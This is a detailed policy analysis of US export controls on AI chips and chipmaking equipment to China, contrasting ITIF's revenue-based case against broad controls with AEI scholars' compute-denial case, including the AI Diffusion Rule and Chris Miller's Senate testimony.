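# ITIF and AEI on AI Chip Export Controls Against China

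## The export controls and the two think tanks

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and of many of the machines that make them. Earlier controls targeted individual companies, chiefly Huawei. The government has revised the rules about once a year since 2022. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy institute in Washington, argues that broad restrictions cost American firms the revenue that pays for their research and push China to build its own chip industry. Several scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank also in Washington, argue that the restrictions leave too many gaps and that the United States should deny China more. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of a chip China can make for itself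 and what a given rule forbids.

### From silicon wafer to AI chip

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a package of several components. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating; some chips contain two or more. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and supply it with data. Packaging, the last step, joins die and memory so closely that data can pass between them quickly. In the AEI report *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) treat logic, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks in China's AI chip production and regard the logic die as the hardest to replicate.

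Chip design and manufacturing are mostly separate businesses. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips and pays the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. The nearest Chinese equivalents are Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), Huawei's main contract manufacturer in China.

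TSMC and SMIC both make logic dies on silicon wafers, which are discs 300 millimetres across. They print a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, a process called lithography, then etch it, and repeat the process layer by layer. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern chip of the 7-nanometre (7 nm) generation goes through more than 80 lithography steps. The nanometre figure names a process node, or generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer process and a denser chip. The factory then cuts the finished wafer into dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and a low yield makes each working die more expensive.

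Most of the machines that do the printing come from one Dutch company, ASML. Its most advanced model uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and a series of mirrors guides that light onto the wafer. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost between $150 million and $400 million each, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses 193 nm light and conventional lenses. Its better form, immersion lithography, sharpens the image with a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer. ASML also ships about 90 percent of immersion machines, but China has been able to buy these in quantity. Multi-patterning, a technique that prints a single layer in several exposures, allowed SMIC to sell 7 nm chips by July 2022 without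 owning any EUV machines.

That date comes from *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The analysis also explains that memory matters so much because an AI chip with slow memory spends most of its time waiting for data, which is prohibitively wasteful in a data centre with 100,000 such chips. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the supply: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. China's strongest candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers build HBM stacks. CXMT had about 1 percent of the world DRAM market in 2023, and at the end of 2024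 it was planning mass production of HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016. Its domestic rival XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), is Huawei's main partner for HBM.

Packaging has drawn less political attention, although TSMC is also strong in CoWoS, the standard method for joining HBM to a logic die. CSIS describes Huawei's 2024 Ascend chips as combining Chinese design, Taiwanese manufacturing and packaging, and Korean memory.

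Little had changed a year later. In *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Miller (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Huawei still depended on Korea for most or all of its HBM and on Taiwan for most or all of its logic dies, some of them bought legally before the controls and some smuggled. Huawei's Ascend shipments are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the company wants to own the production of the die, the memory and the packaging, and has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them. As of June 2026, CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, an overview by a European institute of Asian studies, still listed lithography equipment and memory among the hardest constraints.

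### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The United States can withhold finished chips or chipmaking equipment from China. Chip controls reduce the compute (total calculating capacity) that Chinese companies can buy now, while equipment controls limit what China can produce for itself later. CSIS sees little point in controlling chips without also controlling equipment, since a country that can buy the machines can make its own chips.

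Chips are much easier to control than the machines that make them. Officials can sort chips by a performance threshold, but the same machine can serve two purposes. Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* points out that an immersion DUV machine can print 28 nm chips for cars and appliances, which Washington is content to let China make, or 7 nm chips for Huawei. The US rules therefore divide equipment into two classes. Tools that are useful only for advanced chips face restrictions throughout China. A much longer list of tools, which CSIS calls "node-agnostic", faces restrictions only when the buyer is a named company or the buyer's purpose is advanced production. Enforcing the second set of restrictions requires knowing what happens inside a Chinese factory after delivery, and SemiAnalysis has accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28 nm lines and using them for 7 nm.

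A mistaken sale of equipment is also harder to undo, because the machine keeps producing chips for years and the United States cannot take it back. ASML's older machines do, however, need specialist maintenance about every six months.

US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, before the controls, and then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. These figures understate the trade because they leave out sales through third countries. The Congressional Research Service also observes that the earlier, freer sales brought American firms revenue but helped China develop some competitive capabilities. ITIF stresses the revenue, while the AEI scholars stress the help to China.

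### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. It requires exporters to apply for a licence and rarely forbids a sale outright. It also announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to agree. In practice this comes close to a ban, but BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual cases. An administration can therefore reopen a trade by granting licences, without a new law.

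The Entity List targets buyers, naming foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them controlled goods needs a licence. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations and subsidiaries BIS has named. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed buying American technology. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC acquired American equipment through shell companies and partner firms.

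Most of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, so Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to extend its export controls abroad. Ordinary export law already covers a foreign product with enough American content, usually a quarter of its value. Under the product rule, the United States also claims control over goods with no American parts if they were made with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so in 2020 the United States could forbid TSMC to make chips for Huawei. Samsung and SK Hynix also use American machines, which later allowed Washington to stop Korean HBM from going to China.

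The rule depends on foreign companies' willingness to obey it. CSIS reports that US officials do not expect Chinese firms inside China to comply and instead count on companies in allied countries, which have much to lose in American courts and markets. The rule has failed even there, since Huawei used other design firms as intermediaries to have TSMC make its Ascend dies. The US government did not order TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China until November 2024. Exporters are liable only for violations they know about, and BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

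### The controls from 2019 to December 2024

The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) traces the listing to allegations that Huawei had done business with Iran, and argues that Washington should only have kept the company out of American and allied telecommunications networks. According to an earlier CSIS study, the Commerce Department had concluded by May 2020 that the listing was having some effect but not achieving its aims. That month BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. Huawei had anticipated this and stockpiled enough critical American chips to last several years.

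After these measures against a single company, the Biden administration imposed controls on China as a whole in October 2022. BIS began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to any buyer in China. It also required licences for equipment used to make advanced chips. The strictest provision barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost any good or service to Chinese plants engaged in advanced production. According to CSIS, the controls were meant to cut China off from advanced AI chips, prevent it from obtaining or making substitutes, and limit the damage to American companies by letting them continue to sell less advanced products. Concern for US firms' revenue was therefore part of the policy from the start, and ITIF's complaint is about how much weight it received.

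One threshold in the rules was the speed at which chips exchange data with one another. To comply, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some of their chipmaking equipment, specifically lithography tools, but Fedasiuk and Torres find that the Dutch controls did not fully cover the more advanced immersion machines until September 2024. They consider this a two-year window in which Chinese chipmakers stocked up.

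The October 2023 update closed the gap that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800 to China. BIS now judged chips by their total processing performance and by their performance density, which is performance relative to die size. The restrictions also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so they could not buy chips that were barred to their parents. Nvidia designed more chips to comply with the new rules, including the H20, which has less computing power than the H100 but fast memory, so it is better suited to running AI models than to training them.

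On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended its chip export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until then Chinese firms could buy HBM freely, and Huawei bought large amounts, mostly from Samsung. The new rule limited bandwidth to 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package, which allows sales of HBM2 under strict conditions and bars everything newer. BIS also restricted more equipment, including tools for making HBM and tools that help with multi-patterning, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment, which covers practically every such machine in the world. Companies exporting from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt, but South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify.

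The controls had two notable omissions. They did not cover HBM already built into a finished chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, and they left CXMT off the Entity List. CSIS attributes CXMT's omission to the company's huge equipment purchases, which foreign suppliers did not want to lose, and cites an unconfirmed report that Japan had lobbied to keep it off the list. Delay also weakened the new rule. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were likely, and by early August Chinese buyers were stockpiling.

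In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The second Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 and has since loosened some controls on China and tightened others.

### ITIF and AEI

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for two decades. Daniel Castro, who joined in 2007 and had directed its Center for Data Innovation, took over as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). The institute calls itself nonpartisan and favours policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. All six have a direct interest in chip sales.

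ITIF wants to slow China's advance in the industries that underpin national power, and *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 100 recommendations for doing so. But ITIF opposes particular controls that, in its view, hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Besides Castro, three ITIF authors matter here. ITIF's staff pages list Stephen Ezell as executive vice president for global innovation policy, Trelysa Long as a policy analyst with a focus on economic theory, and Rodrigo Balbontin, who wrote *Backfire*, as an associate director for trade, intellectual property and digital governance.

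AEI is older, founded in 1938, and covers economics, foreign policy and social policy as well as technology. Individuals, foundations and corporations fund it. AEI says it accepts no government money and takes no institutional positions, so its scholars' work on chips represents their own views rather than an AEI policy.

Chris Miller, a nonresident senior fellow and a professor at Tufts University, is the best known of them on this subject. His book *Chip War* won the Financial Times business book award for 2022, according to *Chris Miller Bio* (2026) from USCC, the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China. Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI fellow, advised the State Department on relations with China from 2022 to 2024, according to the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk* page. He now criticises the equipment controls of the administration he served in. His co-author Julia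 Torres is a research assistant in technology policy. Derek Scissors, a senior fellow, came to chips from studying the Chinese economy. USCC's *Derek Scissors Bio* (2024) also lists him as chief economist of the China Beige Book.

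## ITIF's case against broad controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

ITIF agrees that American companies should not supply AI chips to China's military. It objects to controls that close a whole market to American chip designers, because it expects the lost revenue to reduce the United States' technical lead some years later. ITIF made this argument repeatedly in 2025, mostly against the AI Diffusion Rule, and in December it set out the controls it would prefer.

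### The argument from revenue

ITIF first argues that chip designers benefit from scale because they spend heavily on each new generation before selling any of its chips. A company with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary of 5 May 2025, adds that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies.

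There is little doubt about the high fixed costs, but whether losing China leaves American firms short of customers depends on demand elsewhere. If Nvidia can sell every chip TSMC makes for it, a chip barred from China goes to another buyer. Chris Miller raised this possibility in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the Diffusion Rule. Dylan Patel replied that sellers could redirect some chips but not all, because Western countries lacked the data centres to house them. Company accounts can show whether sales outside China made up for the lost sales.

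ITIF expects the extra revenue to go into research. Daniel Castro, then an ITIF vice president, put this most bluntly in ITIF's 13 January 2025 response to the Diffusion Rule, saying that every dollar a customer spends on a Chinese chip instead of an American one moves money from American research to China. Taken literally, this is too strong, because companies spend only part of their revenue on research, and a very profitable company can absorb a loss by paying less to its shareholders. The argument depends on whether a company that loses, say, a tenth of its sales also cuts its research. Economists can test that by comparing companies that sold a lot to China before the controls with similar companies that sold little.

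ITIF also assumes that another supplier will make the sales the controls block, mainly Huawei in China and any foreign company with spare chips elsewhere. If Chinese buyers can easily replace Nvidia's chips, the controls deny them little and a rival gets the revenue, as ITIF fears. If they cannot, Nvidia still loses money, but Chinese companies go without computing power, as Washington intended. If ITIF's assumption holds for China, Chinese suppliers' shipments should have grown by roughly the amount that American firms lost.

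The claim about China's home market is the hardest to test. According to ITIF's December 2025 commentary, *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, American competition inside China denies Chinese chipmakers the chance to build scale at home and then compete abroad. Controls remove that competition, so by this reasoning they should help Huawei. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) describes technological self-reliance as Communist Party doctrine that predates them.

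By ITIF's own figures, the Chinese government created chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the controls of October 2022. ITIF also quotes Miller's estimate that Chinese governments at all levels have probably invested the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, a $52.7 billion American programme, virtually every year since 2014. A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in 2024, so Beijing may well have stepped up an existing effort. A fair test would have to separate the effect of the controls from that of a policy that was growing anyway. ITIF's main example is Huawei, which has faced American restrictions since 2019.

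Broad controls cost American firms some research money and deny Chinese firms some computing power. Even if every premise of ITIF's argument holds, the American lead shrinks only if the lost research matters more than the denied computing power. Which matters more is partly a question of values. ITIF measures the lead largely by the market position of American chip companies, while supporters of the controls care more about who can train the most capable AI models. In *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, Miller (2025) proposes yardsticks that cover both: China's chipmaking capability, the sophistication of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure.

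### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Diffusion Rule extended the dispute beyond China. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions and limits that depended on the destination and the buyer. Commentators sort the destinations into three tiers. The top tier consists of 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe, which could go on buying almost freely. The bottom tier contains China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, for which the rule changed almost nothing. The middle tier contains every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore and Poland, each of which faced a national limit.

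| Destination or buyer | Limit on advanced chips, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Buyers from the 18 allied countries | None, provided they certify that they will not pass the chips on |
| Small orders in the middle tier | About 1,700 a year per recipient, outside the national limit |
| Other buyers in the middle tier | About 50,000 per country for 2025–27, or 100,000 if the government gives security assurances |
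| Vetted companies from the middle tier | About 40,000 per company and country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Vetted companies from the United States or an allied country | At most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier and 7 percent in any one middle-tier country; American companies must keep at least half at home |
| China and the rest of the bottom tier | Presumption of denial |

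BIS wrote the limits in total processing performance, the measure it had used since October 2023. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the national limit of 790 million equals roughly 50,000 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. The conversions come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), except for the 40,000, which follows from the same arithmetic. BIS would presume approval for applications within a country's limit and refuse those beyond it. It set the limits for vetted companies from the middle tier about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

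Sources disagree about how many countries faced national limits. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips*, a commentary of 7 January 2025 on a draft with 20 exempt countries, counts more than 140. ITIF's May commentary gives 120, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) gives about 150. All of the 18 allies except Taiwan belong to the United Nations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, names 22 countries in the bottom tier besides Macau. Subtracting the 17 allies, these 22 countries and the United States from the 193 UN members leaves 153. Brookings' figure is therefore about right, while ITIF's figure of 120 is too low and understates the problem ITIF was complaining about.

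The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A developer would have needed a licence to export a model's weights if they were private and the training had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations. BIS would have refused licences by default outside the allied countries, although companies based in the United States or an allied country could store such weights in most of the world if they met security requirements. The same control applied to foreign developers who trained on chips made with American technology.

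BIS exempted all open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. No existing model reached that threshold when the rule was published, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Customers abroad could still use even the most powerful American models over the internet.

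The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency promised to formalise the repeal by regulation and issue a replacement later. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the administration spent months discussing a new framework without delivering one, and withdrew another planned replacement in March 2026.

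### The dispute over the rule

ITIF conceded in January 2025 that chips were reaching American rivals through third countries. BIS cited public reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Patel said Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and use them remotely. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle's cloud service. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Inspections had not stopped the smuggling. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, recounted reports that Nvidia inspected data centres only once and that the operators then shipped the chips out.

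The rule's designers also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers a further aim, to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could build enough chips to offer an alternative. An earlier deal with G42, an Emirati technology company, showed the leverage such dependence could give the United States. In exchange for Nvidia chips, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. That deal took months to negotiate, and BIS wanted a standard procedure to secure similar commitments elsewhere.

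ITIF thought many governments would resent the pressure. It warned in both of its January pieces that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might well choose China, since only Washington was threatening to cut them off from chips. American officials replied that China had no large surplus to offer. Most countries would also never come near their limit on chip purchases. Goodrich pointed out that the fastest American supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,000 of these chips, fewer than any middle-tier country could have bought.

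The rule still harmed diplomatic relations. The Carnegie Endowment, which found much of the rule's basis sound, noted that it put almost two dozen NATO members in the middle tier, along with India. The Trump administration gave a similar reason for the repeal, saying the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". ITIF was right that the rule would offend other governments, but they would turn to China only if it had chips to sell.

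On that point the defenders had the better evidence in early 2025. ITIF named the Chinese designer Biren as an increasingly competitive supplier and argued that customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But that takes more dies and memory, and China was short of both. Goodrich said that Chinese producers were struggling to fill domestic orders from Baidu and Tencent, and that no one had found a large data centre outside China running on Chinese chips. A foreign buyer would also have had to move its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's MindSpore. Lennart Heim, also of RAND, had a database of about 700 AI systems, with hardware details for 260, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910.

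The rule did not cover Nvidia's H20, so buyers who wanted to avoid the licensing procedure could still order an American chip. The policy assumed that Chinese suppliers would stay weak, which was not guaranteed. Heim considered this assumption the most likely reason for the policy to fail. After the repeal, BIS tried to discourage purchases of Chinese chips directly by warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips.

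Castro objected that controls on model weights would burden American companies with closed models, while foreign competitors could avoid the controls by using open ones. BIS said it did not control open models because none was known to have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the best of them were weaker than the best closed models, and small research groups and businesses depended on them. BIS also required licences only for closed models better than anything available for free, which answers much of Castro's complaint about fairness.

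The rule still left a security gap, because a developer could publish a model of any strength, and the rule would then also have exempted weaker closed models from control. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas makes a related point that supports ITIF's case: middle-tier countries had an incentive to move to open models, and China was using DeepSeek to present itself as the patron of open models.

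ITIF also had practical doubts. Suppose a country may import 25,000 chips and three American companies each apply to ship 10,000. ITIF asked how the government would choose between them and how the companies would know how much of the limit was left. Under the final rule, BIS would publish running totals and require a purchase order with each application to keep out speculative claims. It would choose between companies only by order of approval, which favours those that apply early.

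Instead of national limits, ITIF suggested regulating the largest clusters, of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which few companies can afford and which in some cases are visible in satellite images. This fits one of the rule's aims better than the rule did, because a national limit counts chips scattered among banks and hospitals as if they formed a single training cluster. It does much less about smuggling, because a smuggler can buy modest lots in several countries and assemble the cluster in China, where American officials cannot inspect it. Smuggling was a pressing concern for the rule's defenders. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) warned in April that even a short pause in controls could lead to a surge in stockpiling and smuggling.

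Miller, an AEI scholar, discussed the rule on the ChinaTalk podcast without taking a side. He said it could be seen as a major escalation or as a natural extension of controls that already divided countries into permitted and forbidden. When the host suggested that the rule would hold back other countries' economies, Miller asked whether their continued access to American models over the internet didn't address that concern. His other questions were mostly practical, such as how a company would prove itself trustworthy and what share of the chips sold to middle-tier countries was going to China. Goodrich replied that only the suppliers could know that share. Without it, neither ITIF nor BIS could say how much smuggling the limits would have prevented.

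Oracle and Nvidia, an ITIF donor, lobbied hard against the rule. Its supporters included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Goodrich recommended checking the companies' public warnings against what they told their shareholders, because some had predicted catastrophe and later reported no effect.

### ITIF's proposal of December 2025

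In May 2025, ITIF wrote that the chip controls had "largely been a failure since day one". It argued that they had pushed Huawei and other Chinese firms to close the gap. It exempted only the allied controls on advanced chipmaking equipment from this criticism, and wanted to keep them. Seven months later, it proposed its own regime.

Under this proposal, American companies could not sell chips to organisations on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and the Commerce Department would draw up another list if those two missed anyone. Other Chinese companies could order a newly released chip after a fixed wait, which ITIF suggests setting at 6 or 12 months. American customers would get new chips first, and Nvidia would no longer have to design special chips for China. The US government would not require chipmakers to build in location tracking, which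 ITIF expects would put off foreign customers and let Beijing allege hidden backdoors. It could still require a Chinese buyer to turn on a voluntary location check as a condition of its licence. It would also stop taking a share of export revenue, as it did in August 2025 when it took 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 sales to China.

ITIF's position changed between January and December, though less than the change in tone suggests. In January, Castro called for a strategy of competitiveness, "not containment". In December, the institute listed delaying China's progress among the goals of export policy and accepted a restriction on the newest chips. It still wanted Chinese commercial buyers to have nearly everything else, and it welcomed the Trump administration's recent decision to allow more advanced chips into China.

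The 12-month wait would speed up Chinese AI developers compared with the controls then in force. In May 2025, ITIF reported that analysts expected Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 910C to match the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei was thus about three years behind, and a Chinese company that waited 12 months could have bought an Nvidia chip about two years ahead of the best domestic one. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute judged that China's best chips were falling further behind, which would make access to year-old American chips even more valuable.

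ITIF's proposal would also let unlisted Chinese companies buy unlimited numbers of year-old chips. By contrast, BIS had capped purchases and imposed security conditions to keep vetted companies in friendly countries about 12 months behind the frontier. ITIF's January argument that customers can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them counts against its December proposal, because a Chinese developer could do exactly that. A January 2026 rule sets a fixed performance ceiling, allowing case-by-case approval for China only up to chips of roughly the H200's class (BIS 2026). That ceiling falls further behind the frontier with every new Nvidia generation, while the cut-off under ITIF's wait would advance with the frontier.

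Security would depend mostly on the ban on listed organisations, since any Chinese company not on a list could buy chips. Huawei's sale of Honor and the use of shell companies have shown how buyers get around such lists. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they wouldn't identify who is using a chip over a network.

ITIF has a stronger case if the aim is to slow China's chip industry. If Chinese internet companies can buy last year's Nvidia chips, they have less reason to settle for Huawei's, and Huawei would lose revenue and experience. But imports take few customers from Chinese chipmakers as long as those chipmakers cannot fill their existing orders. Similarly, losing the Chinese market costs Nvidia little when it can sell its whole output elsewhere.

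Beijing can also choose not to depend on American chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that China expects Washington to cut off supplies again at any time and will therefore keep subsidising its own chipmakers whether or not American sales resume. ITIF itself calls it unrealistic to expect China to stay dependent on American chips forever. The Trump administration approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over*, none had received any chips by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected.

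## The case of AEI scholars for denying China advanced chips

While ITIF's case starts with the revenue of American chip companies, the AEI scholars who write about chips start with how much compute Chinese AI companies can get. They argue that AI companies need large amounts of compute to train their models and run them for customers, that China cannot make enough chips to provide it, and that the shortage will last for years. Selling chips to China, they conclude, would give away the main advantage the United States has in AI.

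### What the argument needs to be true

The argument requires only that better software cannot make up for a large shortage of chips, even if compute is not all that matters in AI. Fedasiuk defended this claim in an August 2026 interview with AEI's James Pethokoukis, published in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. He conceded that AI models are becoming cheaper to run, partly because of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each request. But he said companies still need huge numbers of chips to offer AI at scale. American companies can also adopt the same software improvements, and they have more chips to run them on. By contrast, Chatham House, a British institute, expects export controls alone to do little to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and partly because the policy concentrates on hardware (*AI export controls are not the best bargaining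 chip*, 2026).

So far the shortage seems to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve more than it limits the quality of their best models. Fedasiuk and Torres write that China makes far fewer chips than its AI companies need to serve the global public. Yet Rosen (2026) acknowledged in *Our AI Race with China*, on AEI's website, that Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones in April 2026. He attributed this partly to Chinese theft of American technology. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's answers, and one witness at a congressional hearing he attended wanted a task force against it.

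The case for denial also depends on China's chip production falling well short of its demand. Fedasiuk and Torres put that production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute output in 2026. Both figures indicate a severe shortage, though they measure different things. Chinese companies get around part of the shortage by using data centres abroad, and Miller takes press reports of this as evidence that they cannot get enough chips at home. The practice also weakens the policy, since those companies still get the compute.

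How long the shortage must last depends on what the United States can do with the time. Fedasiuk expects the American-led industry to keep its monopoly on high-end compute for at least three years, and he expects China to reach volume production within five or six. Epoch AI does not expect China to expand manufacturing enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. A few years could be decisive if AI companies are racing towards a single breakthrough. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy, American companies have to use those years to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

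The last step assumes that chips sold to China would add to its compute. If each Nvidia chip replaced a Huawei chip, China would gain much less. But as long as Chinese factories cannot meet demand, Chinese companies have reason to use both. A finished Nvidia chip also includes its logic die, memory and packaging, so importing one avoids all three bottlenecks in Chinese production.

ITIF replies that the chips on offer are not America's best. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) notes that the H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Nvidia has since released the much faster Blackwell generation and planned to release the next, Rubin, in 2026. This is a fair answer to the claim that selling the H200 gives away the American lead in chip design, but a weaker answer to the AEI scholars, who are concerned with how much compute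 China has. To address their concern, the H200 should be compared with Chinese chips. Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of the H100, an earlier Hopper chip.

### Miller's Senate testimony

Miller gave the fullest version of the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, shortly before the Trump administration approved H200 sales. He said that leadership in AI depends on computing power, electrical power and "brain power", meaning skilled people. In his assessment, the United States had a commanding lead in computing power and a severe disadvantage in electricity. It probably still led in talent, but by a much smaller and shrinking margin.

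The American position depends heavily on chips because China may have more electricity to spare. Data centres used about 4 percent of American electricity in 2024, and the Department of Energy estimates that this could reach 12 percent by 2028. Large data centres in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection. China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to some analyses that Miller cites, so it would have plenty of power to run any chips it bought. The American shortage also complicates the policy of denial, because a chip withheld from China is of little use to an American company that cannot power it.

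Miller cited a 2023 estimate that 18 percent of the world's leading AI researchers came from the United States but 42 percent worked there, while 47 percent came from China and 28 percent worked there. He warned that the flow of researchers to the United States was weakening. The pandemic kept many young Chinese researchers from studying abroad, and some of them built DeepSeek's models. China has also reportedly taken DeepSeek researchers' passports to keep them in the country. Miller supported chip controls but did not treat them as sufficient, and he said the easiest way for public policy to support American leadership was to strengthen the country's lead in talent.

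Miller expects AI to change many industries over many years, rather than leap suddenly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broadly human abilities. He thinks it will affect national power by raising productivity, by creating global companies that can help with intelligence gathering and political influence, and by making other countries dependent on whoever supplies their data centres. All of these effects depend on how widely companies and governments use AI, and wide use takes a lot of compute. Pethokoukis, in his interview with Fedasiuk, described war games in which the first country to reach superintelligence gains a massive advantage, but Miller's argument does not depend on any country reaching superintelligence.

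His gradual view makes the argument harder to prove, because it implies that the United States has to keep its lead for longer and that the harm from selling chips grows with the number sold. This fits his warning that "large-scale" sales of advanced chips would undermine the American lead. He did not say how many chips would be too many, so his testimony gives officials little help in deciding on a request to sell a few thousand.

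Miller also described four ways the United States could lose its lead in compute. One is that software improvements could make chips less important. Miller replied that the big technology companies in both countries were still investing heavily in data centres. The Chinese spending is the more persuasive evidence, because Chinese companies would gain most from needing fewer chips. Another risk is that China could make better chips than expected. Miller said it was hard to find a credible analyst who expected this soon, and added that investors valued TSMC at more than $1 trillion and SMIC at less than $100 billion. The valuations are weak evidence, since they also reflect how much larger TSMC's existing business is.

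The third risk is a sharp rise in smuggling. Miller could not rule this out, but he saw no evidence that smuggling was large enough to affect the strategic balance. He also thought it implausible that smugglers could supply vast data centres. Building one means connecting thousands of complex chips and servers, which is hard to do with smuggled parts. China had also begun to ban foreign chips from some of its data centres, which might reduce the incentive to smuggle.

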